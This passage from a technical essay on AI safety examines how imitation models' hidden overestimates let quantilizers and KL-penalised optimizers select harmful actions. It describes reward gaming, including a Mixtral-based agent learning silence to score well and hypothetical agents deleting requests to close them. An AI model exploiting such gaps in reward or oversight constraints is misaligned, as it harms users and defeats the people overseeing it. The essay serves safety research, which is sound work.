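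A model that imitates clerks would have the same problem with a new supplier's bank account number. A clerk looks the number up. If the model can't do that but has learned that clerks enter a number at this point, it will enter one too, and the number will almost certainly be wrong.

The exact bound is weaker than the rule of thumb because it subtracts, among other terms, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. If the model is perfectly calibrated and 20% of birthdays are seen once, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least only 8% with a million examples and 18% with 100 million. The subtracted term stays above 0.001 until N exceeds about 30 billion, so for most datasets the theorem can't establish an excess as small as the one in the standard example.

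*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that the probability of a hallucination on realistic inputs can be made negligible. It objects to results, separate from the bound above, showing that for any model there is some set of correct answers on which it fails. Its argument is compatible with the bound, since a model with enough data sees few facts only once. But the probability may no longer be negligible once an optimizer selects among the model's answers.

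### Centaur without a human history

Centaur, the model of human choices from the first section, had an average held-out loss of 0.44 nats, compared with 0.56 for the models that psychologists had built for the individual experiments. It beat those models in all but one experiment.

In this test, Centaur always predicts a real participant's next choice from that participant's earlier choices. A quantilizer that acts over many steps would instead have to continue from its own choices. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a model that Stefano Palminteri and colleagues described in 2017. The model repeats its previous choice with a fixed probability and otherwise switches.

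Suppose a participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines. For 50 trials the first machine pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, and then the odds are reversed without warning. The participant chooses the first machine for 55 trials and the second for the remaining 45. A repetition model that switches machines with probability 1/99 on each trial has an average loss of 0.056 nats on the choices after the first, compared with 0.693 for random guessing, and it predicts all but one of them correctly. But when the model generates its own choices, they don't depend on the payouts. In 37% of runs it never switches, and fewer than 2% of runs start with the first machine and switch exactly once, within ten trials of the reversal.

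Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on this task and two others, both with the participants' history and without it.

In the slot-machine task, Centaur predicted choices better than the original Llama model but adapted less to the reversal when it played alone. In some runs it chose the first machine every time, and in others it seemed to switch at random. Llama's behaviour was closer to the data. But the data came from a standard formula for learning from reward, not from people, so this comparison shows only indirectly how far Centaur was from human behaviour.

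In the horizon task, people made four prescribed choices between two options and then either one or six free choices. People explore more when they have six, because they can use what they learn. Centaur's loss was about as good as the specialized model's, but when it made its own choices, it did not explore more with six free choices than with one.

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, participants must discover a sorting rule from feedback and notice when it changes. Centaur, which had not trained on this test, predicted people's choices less well than a specialized model did. When it played alone, it made far more errors than people did, both by sticking to old rules and by abandoning correct ones.

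Binz and colleagues had run their own simulations of this kind, which they describe as a much stronger test than prediction, and reached a more favourable conclusion. They found that Centaur earned about as much as people in the horizon task and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. They compared estimates of how strongly each simulated participant valued information, whereas Namazova and colleagues compared the share of optimal choices from trial to trial. Both findings could be true, because a model can match people on one measure of behaviour and not on another.

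Binz and colleagues also simulated the two-step task, which measures how much people plan ahead rather than repeat whatever was last rewarded. Centaur reproduced the range of human strategies, from pure planning to pure repetition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) criticizes how Centaur's performance has been interpreted, but accepts that its distribution of strategies corresponds to the human one. In a third simulation, Centaur predicted people's moves in economic games with 64% accuracy and an artificial player's moves with 35%. Human participants also find the artificial player harder to predict.

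The failures that Namazova and colleagues found don't clearly show the error in the standard example. People often choose both slot machines, so neither choice belongs to the set A of actions that people never take. Centaur may overestimate the probability of staying with a losing machine even after a typical human history. Or it may predict well after human histories but badly after its own, which can soon differ from anything a participant did. The experiments don't separate these two causes, but asking Centaur for only one choice after each human history would isolate the first.

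The excess is easier to see if a whole run of 100 trials counts as one action. Hardly anybody sticks with the losing machine for 50 trials, so runs like that do belong to A. Suppose a quarter of a model's runs were like this and people never produced any. By the same formula as before, this would raise the loss by at least −ln(1 − 0.25) = 0.29 nats per run, or about 0.003 nats per choice. A model could therefore fail to adapt in a quarter of its runs and still have an excellent average loss per choice.

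The closest thing to a reply is *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), by Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, who include several people who worked on Centaur and one of the critics, Younes Strittmatter. They accept that Centaur's behaviour differs from people's in places, and ask whether it can still be useful. In their study, AI agents proposed theories of how people choose between two products, tested them on Centaur's simulated choices, and revised them over 25 rounds.

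The two resulting theories predicted real people's choices in ten other experiments with mean squared errors of 0.021 and 0.034. Two well-known theories had errors of 0.110 and 0.161. Theories that the same procedure had developed from human data did slightly better, at 0.018. Jagadish and colleagues explain that the simulated choices only had to be realistic enough to show which of two theories was better. They also used a task in which each choice was independent of earlier ones, so Centaur could not drift away from human histories. They recommend returning to human participants for experiments unlike those in Centaur's training data, citing *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, in which Liu and Ding (2026) question how well Centaur understands instructions.

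A quantilizer can't rely on this kind of tolerance. If two theories of how clerks handle invoices both predict that clerks never delete a request, simulated clerks who deleted one request in a thousand would hardly affect the comparison between the theories. But they would be an unsafe base distribution, because the quantilizer's cap on deletions depends on that rate.

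## How much harm can an undetected excess do once an optimizer selects from the model?

Suppose every action in A scores higher than anything the clerks do, as deleting a request might when the company counts closed requests. A quantilizer with Q as its base keeps the top-scoring actions that together hold a share q of Q's probability. The actions in A come first and hold ε. Ordinary actions fill the rest of the selection, so the share of the quantilizer's actions that lie in A is

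ε/q,

or 1 if q is smaller than ε.

| q | Share of actions in A | Share in A with the best of 1/q samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 63% |

The last column is for Jermyn's version of the quantilizer, which takes an action from A whenever at least one of its 1/q samples is in A. This happens with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/q).

If the assistant handles 1,000 requests a week, sampling directly from Q would produce about one action from A each week. With q = 0.01 there would be 100, and with q = 0.001 every action would be one that a clerk would never take. The held-out log loss is the same in every case, because the developers compute it for Q, before any selection.

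Suppose each action in A costs the company $5,000. Sampling from Q then costs an average of $5 per request, and using the quantilizer with q = 0.01 costs an average of $500. The guarantee allows this because $500 is exactly 1/q times the average cost under Q, even though clerks do no damage of this kind.

### When the score does not favour A

The share ε/q is the worst case. If the score ranks everything in A below the ordinary actions, a quantilizer with any q up to 0.999 never selects from A. If only a hundredth of the excess is on high-scoring actions such as deletion, and the rest is on low-scoring oddities such as answering in verse, the share in A is 0.1% at q = 0.01 and 1% at q = 0.001. Selection therefore removes much of a model's harmless nonsense. It would probably discard most of the garbled sentences whose probability was overestimated by the models LeBrun and colleagues tested.

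Legitimate actions that score equally high also dilute the excess. If clerks close 1% of requests as duplicates at a glance, and this scores as well as a deletion, a quantilizer that chooses among tied actions in proportion to Q picks an action from A about 9% of the time, however small q is.

The developers can't count on either kind of luck. Clerks could close a request in a second by deleting it, but they don't, because somebody is waiting for an answer. If the score omits this reason, deletion rates highly because it is fast. When people never do something that would score very well, there is often a good reason, and the designers may have forgotten to include it in the score.

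Another option is to make the score itself cautious. *RLHF*, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model to produce answers that a reward model, which predicts human judgements, rates highly. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model so that it does not overrate unfamiliar answers. Training with an ordinary reward model worked much better under a penalty for straying from the starting model, while training with the pessimistic one worked better without the penalty. The excess in Q would matter little if a score reliably rated deletions low, but designers use quantilizers because they expect their score to contain mistakes of this kind.

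### What a known forward KL would guarantee

Log loss would give strong protection if the developers knew the forward KL. For any set of actions that people never take, the forward KL is at least −ln(1 − Q(A)). If it is at most κ, then

Q(A) ≤ 1 − e^(−κ),

which is slightly less than κ. The quantilizer's share of actions in A is then at most about κ/q. This holds for every such set at once, so the developers would not need to know what A contains or which actions the score favours.

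| q | Forward KL that keeps the share in A to 1% (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.001 | 0.00001 |

These requirements are hard to meet. The models that Oh and Gobet compared on human choices, whose scores seemed to have reached a floor, differed by up to 0.028 nats, which is 2,800 times the last figure. The bound must also allow for all of the forward KL coming from A. In the earlier expense-claims example, the model put no probability on actions clerks never take, but its forward KL was 0.027 nats. From that figure alone, the developers could rule out a share above 27% at q = 0.1, but could not rule out any share at q = 0.01.

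A test score alone gives some limit on κ. The entropy of a choice among separate actions cannot be negative, so the forward KL cannot exceed the expected loss. Apart from sampling error, Centaur's loss of 0.44 nats therefore implies that Centaur puts at most 36% of its probability on choices people never make. This limit is useless for any q below 0.36. Lowering it requires knowing how much of the 0.44 is entropy. Even if the entropy were known exactly, confirming a forward KL of 0.00001 at two standard errors would take 40 billion records when the loss has a standard deviation of 1 nat.

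### Guarantees that do not use the score

Theorists can avoid the entropy floor by deriving a bound from the way the model was chosen. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, consider a developer who has a finite list of candidate models and picks the one with the lowest log loss on n recorded cases. They assume realizability, meaning that the true distribution P is on the list. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen model then satisfies

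Σ (√Q(a) − √P(a))² ≤ 2 ln(N/δ)/n,

where N is the number of candidates. The left side is the squared Hellinger distance. They use it instead of KL because a single recorded action with a tiny probability can make log loss enormous, while this distance never exceeds 2.

If people never take an action, its term in the sum is Q(a). The right side therefore also limits Q(A), and dividing it by q limits the quantilizer's share. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, about 3.4 million cases are enough to keep Q(A) below 0.00001. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the 40 billion records in the previous calculation.

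So few are enough because training compares all the candidates on the same records, which cancels most of the noise. In the standard example, P has a lower loss than Q on every record, so a developer who had P among the candidates and always picked the lowest loss would never choose Q. A candidate with an excess can be selected only if it happens to fit the ordinary records better than P does.

The bound also holds when each a is a whole sequence of actions, and its right side grows with the number of steps only if longer sequences require more candidates. Foster and colleagues trained models to imitate a simulated walker and a program that plays an Atari game. The imitators' shortfall in reward did not grow as episodes became longer. It did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order, which the researchers attribute to the more complex model that longer sequences require.

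For the clerks' assistant, however, counting every possible model makes the required number of cases impractically large. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, so keeping Q(A) below 0.00001 would take about 2 × 10¹⁵ cases. Finer measures of a model's complexity give smaller numbers, but they still depend on realizability. Foster and colleagues ensured realizability in their experiments by giving the imitator the same architecture as the expert, which nobody can do when the experts are clerks.

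The guarantee does not hold without realizability. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that log loss can then select a model whose squared distance from the truth grows in proportion to sequence length, even when a much closer candidate is available. Any other objective that sums per-step losses has the same weakness. A method exists that avoids it, but it requires an impractical amount of computation.

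An imitator may still be fairly safe when no optimizer selects from it. If it departs from human conduct once in a thousand requests, the consequences are limited to those occasions. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. Their paper with two coauthors, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, is much less reassuring about optimizers that use an imitator as their anchor.

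### Optimizers under a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty trains an agent to earn reward while keeping its divergence from a base model, KL(agent‖base), small. Training can either subtract a penalty from the reward or cap the divergence at a fixed value. A quantilizer is a special case, since its divergence is ln(1/q). Unlike a quantilizer, a general agent can raise the probability of A without changing the relative probabilities of ordinary actions, which requires less divergence than quantilizing does.

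| Share of actions in A | Least divergence from Q (nats) | Divergence of a quantilizer with this share (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.014 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 4.6 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 6.2 |
| 100% | 6.9 | 6.9 |

In every row, the agent's divergence from P is infinite, so any finite budget with P as the base would rule out A completely. But a budget of 6.9 nats is enough to let the agent do A every time when Q is the base.

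Cohen and colleagues use the two-action example described earlier to prove that, for any positive tolerance t, the agent and the trusted person can both be within t of the imitator while the agent's divergence from the person is infinite. This happens when the imitator and the agent both take the forbidden action with probability t/2 (or ½ if t exceeds 1). For t up to 1, the person's divergence from the imitator is then −ln(1 − t/2), which is less than t. With t = 0.002, the forbidden action has probability 0.001, as in the standard example.

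The agent in this proof does not optimize, and it does the forbidden thing only as often as the imitator does. An infinite divergence therefore need not mean much harm. The harm depends on how much the budget lets the agent raise the probability of doing the forbidden thing.

Limiting total variation distance instead of KL can make matters worse. Total variation distance measures how much probability the agent has moved. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under this limit, the agent increases only the probability of actions that are optimal for its score, even when the imitator is perfect. If the limit is 0.01, an agent based on P itself can delete 1% of requests.

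### Why more training data may not help

The other main result of Cohen and colleagues concerns new situations. Their imitator is Solomonoff induction, an idealized Bayesian predictor. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about how people behave and gives a b-bit program a prior weight of 2⁻ᵇ.

For any program that models the clerks and fits the records, we can write a second that agrees with it until something happens for the first time, such as an invoice arriving in Swiss francs, and from then on closes as many requests as possible by any means. No record contains such an invoice, so both programs fit the records equally well, and their relative weight depends only on their length. If the second is b bits longer, it has at least 2⁻ᵇ times the weight of the first.

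The same construction works for every hypothesis, so after the first Swiss invoice the imitator assigns ruthless optimization a probability of at least about 2⁻ᵇ, even if no clerk ever behaved that way. Here b is the extra length needed to describe the score, the new event and a target level of performance, plus a fixed amount of code for planning. An agent that switches to this behaviour diverges from the imitator by at most 0.69b nats.

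With b = 10, the excess would be about 0.001, but nobody could write such a program in ten bits. If it took 1,000 bits, the divergence could be as high as 693 nats. That would exceed any tight limit, so the theorem matters mainly when the penalty is loose or the stakes are long-term. The agent incurs this divergence only once, and it adds none while imitating the clerks before the new event. If it then collects reward over millions of steps, the penalty for 693 nats may be small by comparison.

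The bound has no term for the amount of training data. More data leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, reaching a particular time step is always a new event, and it is a simple one if the step's number has a short description, as some enormous numbers do.

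These results are about an imitator that no computer can run exactly. They also assume an agent that can find near-optimal behaviour, and they are alarming only if such behaviour is harmful. Trained networks might rule out strange hypotheses more firmly than Solomonoff induction does, or might generalize worse, and the theorem alone doesn't settle which.

### A teacher that says nothing

Cohen and colleagues therefore tested part of the argument on Mixtral 8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. They trained an agent to write the teacher's side of a 256-token conversation while Mixtral wrote the student's. A small separate model rated how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this rating as its reward. The agent was also built on Mixtral, and its design limited its total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

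The agents with a budget of 20 nats learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student usually was too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. These agents also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. The agents with 10 nats had too few to change the spacing or reliably make the student silent, but they used almost all of them to move towards the same pattern.

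Most of the divergence came in the first few replies. Once a transcript contained several silences, Mixtral predicted more of them, so the agent could stay silent with little further divergence. Cohen and colleagues also doubled the length of the conversation while keeping the same limit on total divergence, which halved the divergence per token. Silence was about as common as in the shorter conversation when the limit was 10 nats, and more common when it was 20. They advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per token.

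GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts. It rated Mixtral's own teacher better than the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. It rated the 10-nat agent better than the 20-nat agent 82% of the time.

Nobody can compute the agent's divergence from the people who wrote Mixtral's training text, so Cohen and colleagues argue from plausibility. An agent that always shows some behaviour can be within 10 nats of a distribution only if that distribution gives the behaviour a probability of at least e⁻¹⁰, or one in 22,026. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training text has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent is more than 10 nats from the human distribution, although it is within 10 nats of Mixtral.

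This guess is reasonable, but it depends on how consistently the agent shows the pattern. If only half of its conversations did, the rate among people would have to be below about one in two billion for the pattern alone to imply a divergence above 10 nats. Web text also contains blank forms and damaged transcripts, which might make runs of empty replies less rare than they seem.

By the same arithmetic, an optimizer can use a very small excess. With a budget of 10 nats, it can take a behaviour with probability 0.000045 and make it the only thing the agent does. An excess of that size would add 0.000045 nats per conversation to Mixtral's log loss. With 20 nats, the initial probability could be as low as one in 485 million. Detecting an excess that small from the average loss would take about 10¹⁸ conversations, even if the loss varied by only 1 nat.

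Cohen and colleagues call their result bad but not catastrophic, and both Mixtral and the agent's training were too weak to test the theorem directly. In the theorem, the harmful behaviour is simple because it is optimal. Silence is simple whether or not it is optimal, so the experiment does not test that step. It does support the claim that an optimizer can steer an imitator into a simple pattern with little penalty.

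### Responses and later practice

On the forum LessWrong, readers of a post by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. One reader suggested applying the penalty at several scales, to the tokens and to a summary of the whole text. The summary of a conversation in which nobody speaks would look odd, even if each silence added little to the penalty. However, another model would have to estimate how probable each summary is, and it could also overestimate rare ones.

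Others disagreed about whether staying close to human behaviour is the right aim. One argued that a reward can apply well beyond familiar behaviour, since people would reward a cure for malaria even if it involved steps they would never have taken. A strict limit on unfamiliar steps would also block useful steps like these.

The practice that Cohen and colleagues criticized in 2024 has also changed. *ARMOR* (2026) describes the penalties for moving away from a reference model in standard reinforcement learning as usually minimal. In its experiments on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, performance quickly worsened when the reference was the original base model, so it used the best version from earlier in training instead. This protects what the agent has learned, but if the best-scoring version already deletes requests, staying close to it preserves the deletions.

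### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL limit but using the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda. This imitator underestimates the probability of each action by using the lowest probability that any of several plausible models of the person gives it. These estimates can add up to less than one, and the imitator asks the person with the remaining probability.

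Suppose three models of the expense clerk remain plausible.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.663 | 0.60 |
| Ask for a receipt | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.233 | 0.20 |
| Reject | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.10 |
| Delete the claim | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Let a clerk decide | | | | | 0.10 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator with equal confidence in the three models averages them, so it deletes one claim in 300. The cautious imitator never deletes a claim on its own and passes one in ten to a clerk.

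If the true distribution P is among the plausible models, the minimum probability they give an action can't exceed its probability under P. The cautious imitator uses this minimum, so it gives probability zero to any action that people never take. An agent's KL divergence from the imitator is also at least as large as its divergence from P, so a KL budget applied to the imitator is at least as strict as the same budget applied to P. A quantilizer benefits too, because its cap of 1/q times the minimum is no higher than the cap its designers originally wanted, 1/q times P.

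The method ranks models by posterior weight and treats a model as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. If P has prior weight w, it stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. A smaller α is therefore safer, but it admits more models, which disagree more often and lead to more questions.

The questions do become rarer. The sum over all time of the cube of the probability of asking has a finite expected value, at most

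|𝒜| α⁻³ (24/w + 12),

where |𝒜| is the number of possible actions. With three actions, w = 10⁻⁶ and α = 10⁻⁸, which keeps P in the set with 99% probability, this is about 7 × 10³¹. The bound would allow the imitator to ask at every step for longer than any company will exist.

In a simulation, the imitator did far better than the bound. It recommended restaurants to three demanding clients of a travel agency, and had 531,441 candidate models of the human agent it was learning from. With α = 10⁻¹⁴, it asked the agent about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client left. Only three eighths of the steps required a recommendation, so it asked in about 4% of those. But the true model was among the candidates, and there were few enough candidates to search completely.

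Neither condition holds for a large language model imitating people, and nobody knows how to compute the minimum over all its plausible alternatives. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a collection of separately trained models might approximate it. But they are reluctant to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the collection covers every relevant possibility. They also accept that an agent under this limit may be only moderately better than people, since it can't use radically unfamiliar methods.

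Later theory supports asking for help under certain conditions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, show that when mistakes can be irreparable, any algorithm in general either keeps asking its mentor or almost certainly causes a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that is learnable in the usual sense, both the rate of questions and the shortfall in safety can approach zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this to agents that must also earn reward. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, also search for cautious but plausible hypotheses to reject dangerous actions, but a practical version remains an open problem.

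*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a version that developers can run today. The method combines k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. It picks a model at random, draws an output from it, and computes the probability that each of the k models gives that output. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k. After R rejections, it gives no answer. For any set of unsafe outputs, the chance of returning one of them is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models.

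Suppose the company trains three imitators, each with an excess of 0.001, but on different actions. The other two models give each excess action zero probability, so with s = 2 the two lowest probabilities are both zero and the method never accepts it. The accepted actions therefore follow P exactly. If two models share the same excess, half of it remains, and if all three share it, all of it remains. Models trained on the same records by the same method could easily make the same mistake.

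In a small test, Kalai and colleagues combined two ordinary sources of images with one that hid a credit card number in each picture. Over 30 prompts, the method never returned an image with a hidden number. It gave no answer to 37% of the prompts when allowed one try, but answered all of them when allowed four. Long texts are harder because even harmless language models can give the same text very different probabilities, and the method then rejects nearly everything. The method works much better for choosing from a short list of actions, provided the models do not share an excess.

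## Which divergences respond to the overestimates a quantilizer would use?

A divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Held-out log loss estimates forward KL plus the unknown floor. Most other divergences are not the penalty of any scoring rule, so Brehmer and Strokorb's limit on proper rules doesn't apply to them. Some become infinite if Q gives any probability to an action that people never take.

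The table below compares seven divergences on three errors. In the standard example, P(A) = 0 and Q(A) = 0.001. In the one-in-a-million case, clerks take the actions in A once in a million requests, and Q(A) is still 0.001. The last column uses the expense clerk example from the first section, where the model approves 60% of claims instead of 70% and asks for a receipt 30% of the time instead of 20%. That model overestimates no action's probability by more than a factor of 1.5, so it would loosen a quantilizer's caps very little.

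| Divergence | Definition | Standard example | One in a million | Expense clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Largest Q(X) − P(X) over all sets X | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Jensen–Shannon | Average of KL(P‖M) and KL(Q‖M), with M = (P + Q)/2 | 0.00035 | 0.00034 | 0.0070 |
| Forward KL | Σ P ln(P/Q) | 0.0010 | 0.00099 | 0.027 |
| Reverse KL | Σ Q ln(Q/P) | infinite | 0.0059 | 0.029 |
| χ²(Q‖P) | Σ (Q − P)²/P | infinite | 1.0 | 0.064 |
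| Largest ratio | Largest Q(a)/P(a) | infinite | 1,000 | 1.5 |
| Hockey-stick, γ = 10 | Largest Q(X) − 10P(X) over all sets X | 0.001 | 0.00099 | 0 |

Total variation, Jensen–Shannon and forward KL are 20 to 100 times larger for the expense clerk than for the dangerous errors. Jensen–Shannon is insensitive to these errors because it compares Q with the midpoint M, which contains half of Q, so even an action that people never take is only twice as likely under Q as under M.

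Reverse KL is infinite in the standard example, but in the one-in-a-million case it is only six times as large as forward KL, and only a fifth as large as reverse KL for the expense clerk's harmless error. χ², the largest ratio and the hockey-stick divergence are all much larger for the dangerous errors than for the harmless one, for which the hockey-stick divergence is zero.

Several of these belong to one family, the Rényi divergences, which have an adjustable order α:

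D_α(P‖Q) = ln(Σ P^α Q^(1−α))/(α − 1).

Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, show that the Rényi divergence D_α(P‖Q) is KL at order 1, ln(1 + χ²) at order 2, and the logarithm of the largest ratio P/Q at order infinity. Raising the order of forward KL doesn't reveal the excess in the standard example, even though the divergence never decreases as the order rises. P in that example is Q with A removed and the rest rescaled, so D_α(P‖Q) is −ln(1 − ε), or 0.0010005, at every order.

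The order α matters when P and Q are exchanged. For orders below 1, D_α(Q‖P) is 0.0010005 × α/(1 − α), which gives 0.009 at α = 0.9 and 0.099 at α = 0.99. It is infinite for orders of 1 and above. In the one-in-a-million case, D_α(Q‖P) is 0.0059 at order 1, 0.69 at order 2 and 6.9 at order infinity.

### How sensitive is reverse KL?

Reverse KL is the usual recommendation for keeping a model away from outputs that its target rarely produces. Developers use it mostly in distillation, where a student model learns to match a teacher. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) notes that recent work advocates reverse KL because it discourages the student from putting probability where the teacher puts little. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) says that reverse KL is increasingly replacing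 forward KL because it performs better in practice.

For a rare action with true probability m that Q makes k times too likely, reverse KL is approximately

m(k ln k − k + 1).

Per unit of excess probability, this is about ln k − 1 when k is large. Forward KL never rises much above one nat per unit, so reverse KL is an improvement, though it grows only logarithmically with k. The next table holds Q(A) at 0.001 while the actions in A become rarer among people.

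| P(A) | Forward KL | Reverse KL | χ²(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.00067 | 0.0014 | 0.0081 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.00099 | 0.0059 | 1.0 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.0010 | 0.013 | 1,000 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.0010 | 0.020 | 1,000,000 |

Even if Q makes an action a billion times too likely, reverse KL is smaller than it is for the expense clerk's harmless error. A developer who knew the reverse KL of a realistic imitator, which makes many ordinary errors, could therefore miss the overestimate. χ² grows in proportion to k, and so does the damage to a quantilizer's cap.

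Reverse KL also encourages mode-seeking, and *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence* warns that it makes students overconfident and their output less varied. If clerks refer one request in a thousand to the legal department and Q never does, reverse KL is only 0.001 nats. For a quantilizer, overlooking this omission is better than overlooking an overestimate. An agent that never refers requests to the legal department may be less useful, but omitting the referrals raises its caps on other actions by only 0.1%.

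If people never take an action, reverse KL, χ² and the largest ratio are infinite whether Q gives that action a probability of 0.001 or 10⁻³⁰. Neural networks usually give every possible output some probability, so an infinite value would be unsurprising, and the developers could not tell from it whether the error was large enough to matter.

### A divergence that fits the guarantee

The quantilizer's guarantee itself suggests what to measure. Let the hidden cost c(a) lie between 0 and 1, where 1 is the worst that can happen. The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost under Q. To relate this to P, choose a factor γ of at least 1 by which Q may overestimate an action without causing much concern, and write Q(a) as γP(a) plus the difference Q(a) − γP(a). The difference is positive only where Q overestimates by more than γ, and no cost exceeds 1, so

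Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ γ Σ P(a)c(a) + E_γ,

where E_γ is the sum of the positive differences. This is the same as the largest value of Q(X) − γP(X) over all sets X. Dividing by q gives the bound for the quantilizer:

expected cost ≤ (γ × expected cost under P + E_γ)/q.

Liu, Cuff and Verdú (2015), in *E_γ-Resolvability*, study E_γ, also called the hockey-stick divergence because the graph of max(x − γ, 0) is flat and then rises. At γ = 1 it is total variation. They point out that researchers in differential privacy also use E_γ. In that field, someone who sees the output of a computation should learn little about any one person in the database, so adding or removing that person may make a set of outputs at most γ times as likely, plus a small allowance. A quantilizer's designers need the same kind of guarantee, that Q(X) ≤ γP(X) + E_γ for every set X, where Q is the imitator's distribution and P is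 people's.

Suppose the model of the expense clerk makes both kinds of mistake, approving too few claims, as before, and also deleting one claim in a thousand. The worst action costs the company $5,000, and the clerk's own actions cause an average of $0.50 in unnoticed damage per claim. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer based on the clerk's true probabilities would cause an average of at most $50 in such damage per claim.

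| γ | E_γ | Bound on expected cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1007 | $50,400 |
| 1.5 | 0.0010 | $575 |
| 10 | 0.0010 | $1,000 |

The bound at γ = 1 is useless because no action can cost more than $5,000. Total variation includes the extra requests for receipts in full, although they are harmless. At γ = 1.5 those requests no longer contribute to E_γ, and the clerk's $0.50 rises only to $0.75. Almost all the remaining bound comes from the deletions. Forward KL could not separate the two errors in this way. A developer who knew several values of E_γ could use whichever gave the lowest bound.

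Liu and colleagues also prove a version of the triangle inequality. Applied to a quantilizer with distribution S, it is

E_γ/q(S‖P) ≤ E_1/q(S‖Q) + E_γ(Q‖P)/q,

where the subscripts on the first two terms are γ/q and 1/q. The middle term is zero, because a quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as its base does. The errors of the imitator and the optimizer therefore combine in a predictable way. KL has no triangle inequality, as Cohen and colleagues showed with their two-action example.

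Their definition assumes that everything possible under one distribution is possible under the other, which is false in the standard example. *Hockey stick f-divergences* (Hiai, Mosonyi and Tomamichel, 2026) gives a definition without that restriction and shows that a large class of divergences, including KL, χ² and total variation, are weighted sums of hockey-stick divergences. *f-divergence Inequalities* (2015) had proved this for pairs of distributions that rule out the same actions.

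For forward KL, *Layer Cake Representations for Quantum Divergences* (2025) gives the formula

KL(P‖Q) = ∫ (E_γ(P‖Q)/γ + E_γ(Q‖P)/γ²) dγ, from γ = 1 to infinity.

Forward KL measures overestimates through E_γ(Q‖P), with weights 1/γ² that add up to 1. In the standard example, E_γ(Q‖P) is 0.001 for every γ, so the overestimate contributes exactly 0.001 nats, and the slight underestimate of ordinary actions contributes the other 0.0000005. Reverse KL gives overestimates the weight 1/γ, which adds up to infinity, but only logarithmically. χ²(Q‖P) gives them the weight 2 at every γ, so overestimates by a factor of 1,000 count as heavily as overestimates by a factor of 2. The order of the divergences in the first table follows from these weights.

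### Very rare disasters and costs without a limit

χ² gives a bound on individual events that is especially useful for very rare ones. For any set of actions X,

Q(X) ≤ P(X) + √(χ² P(X)).

The bound follows from writing each difference Q(a) − P(a) as the product of (Q(a) − P(a))/√P(a) and √P(a), then applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the sum over X. In the one-in-a-million case, the bound is 0.000001 + 0.000999, which is exactly Q(A).

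If χ² is 1 and people take an action once in ten billion requests, Q can take it at most about once in 100,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would then take it at most once in a thousand requests. Reverse KL gives much weaker protection. If the developers knew only that reverse KL was 0.0059, as in the one-in-a-million case, Q could still give that action a probability of 0.0004, which is 40 times the limit when χ² is 1.

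A known χ² also limits the hockey-stick divergence. Maximizing the event bound minus γP(X) over P(X) gives

E_γ ≤ χ²/(4(γ − 1)).

With χ² = 1 and γ = 100, this bound is 0.0025, while the true value in the one-in-a-million case is 0.0009. *On f-Divergences* (2018) gives upper bounds on the hockey-stick divergence in terms of both χ² and KL.

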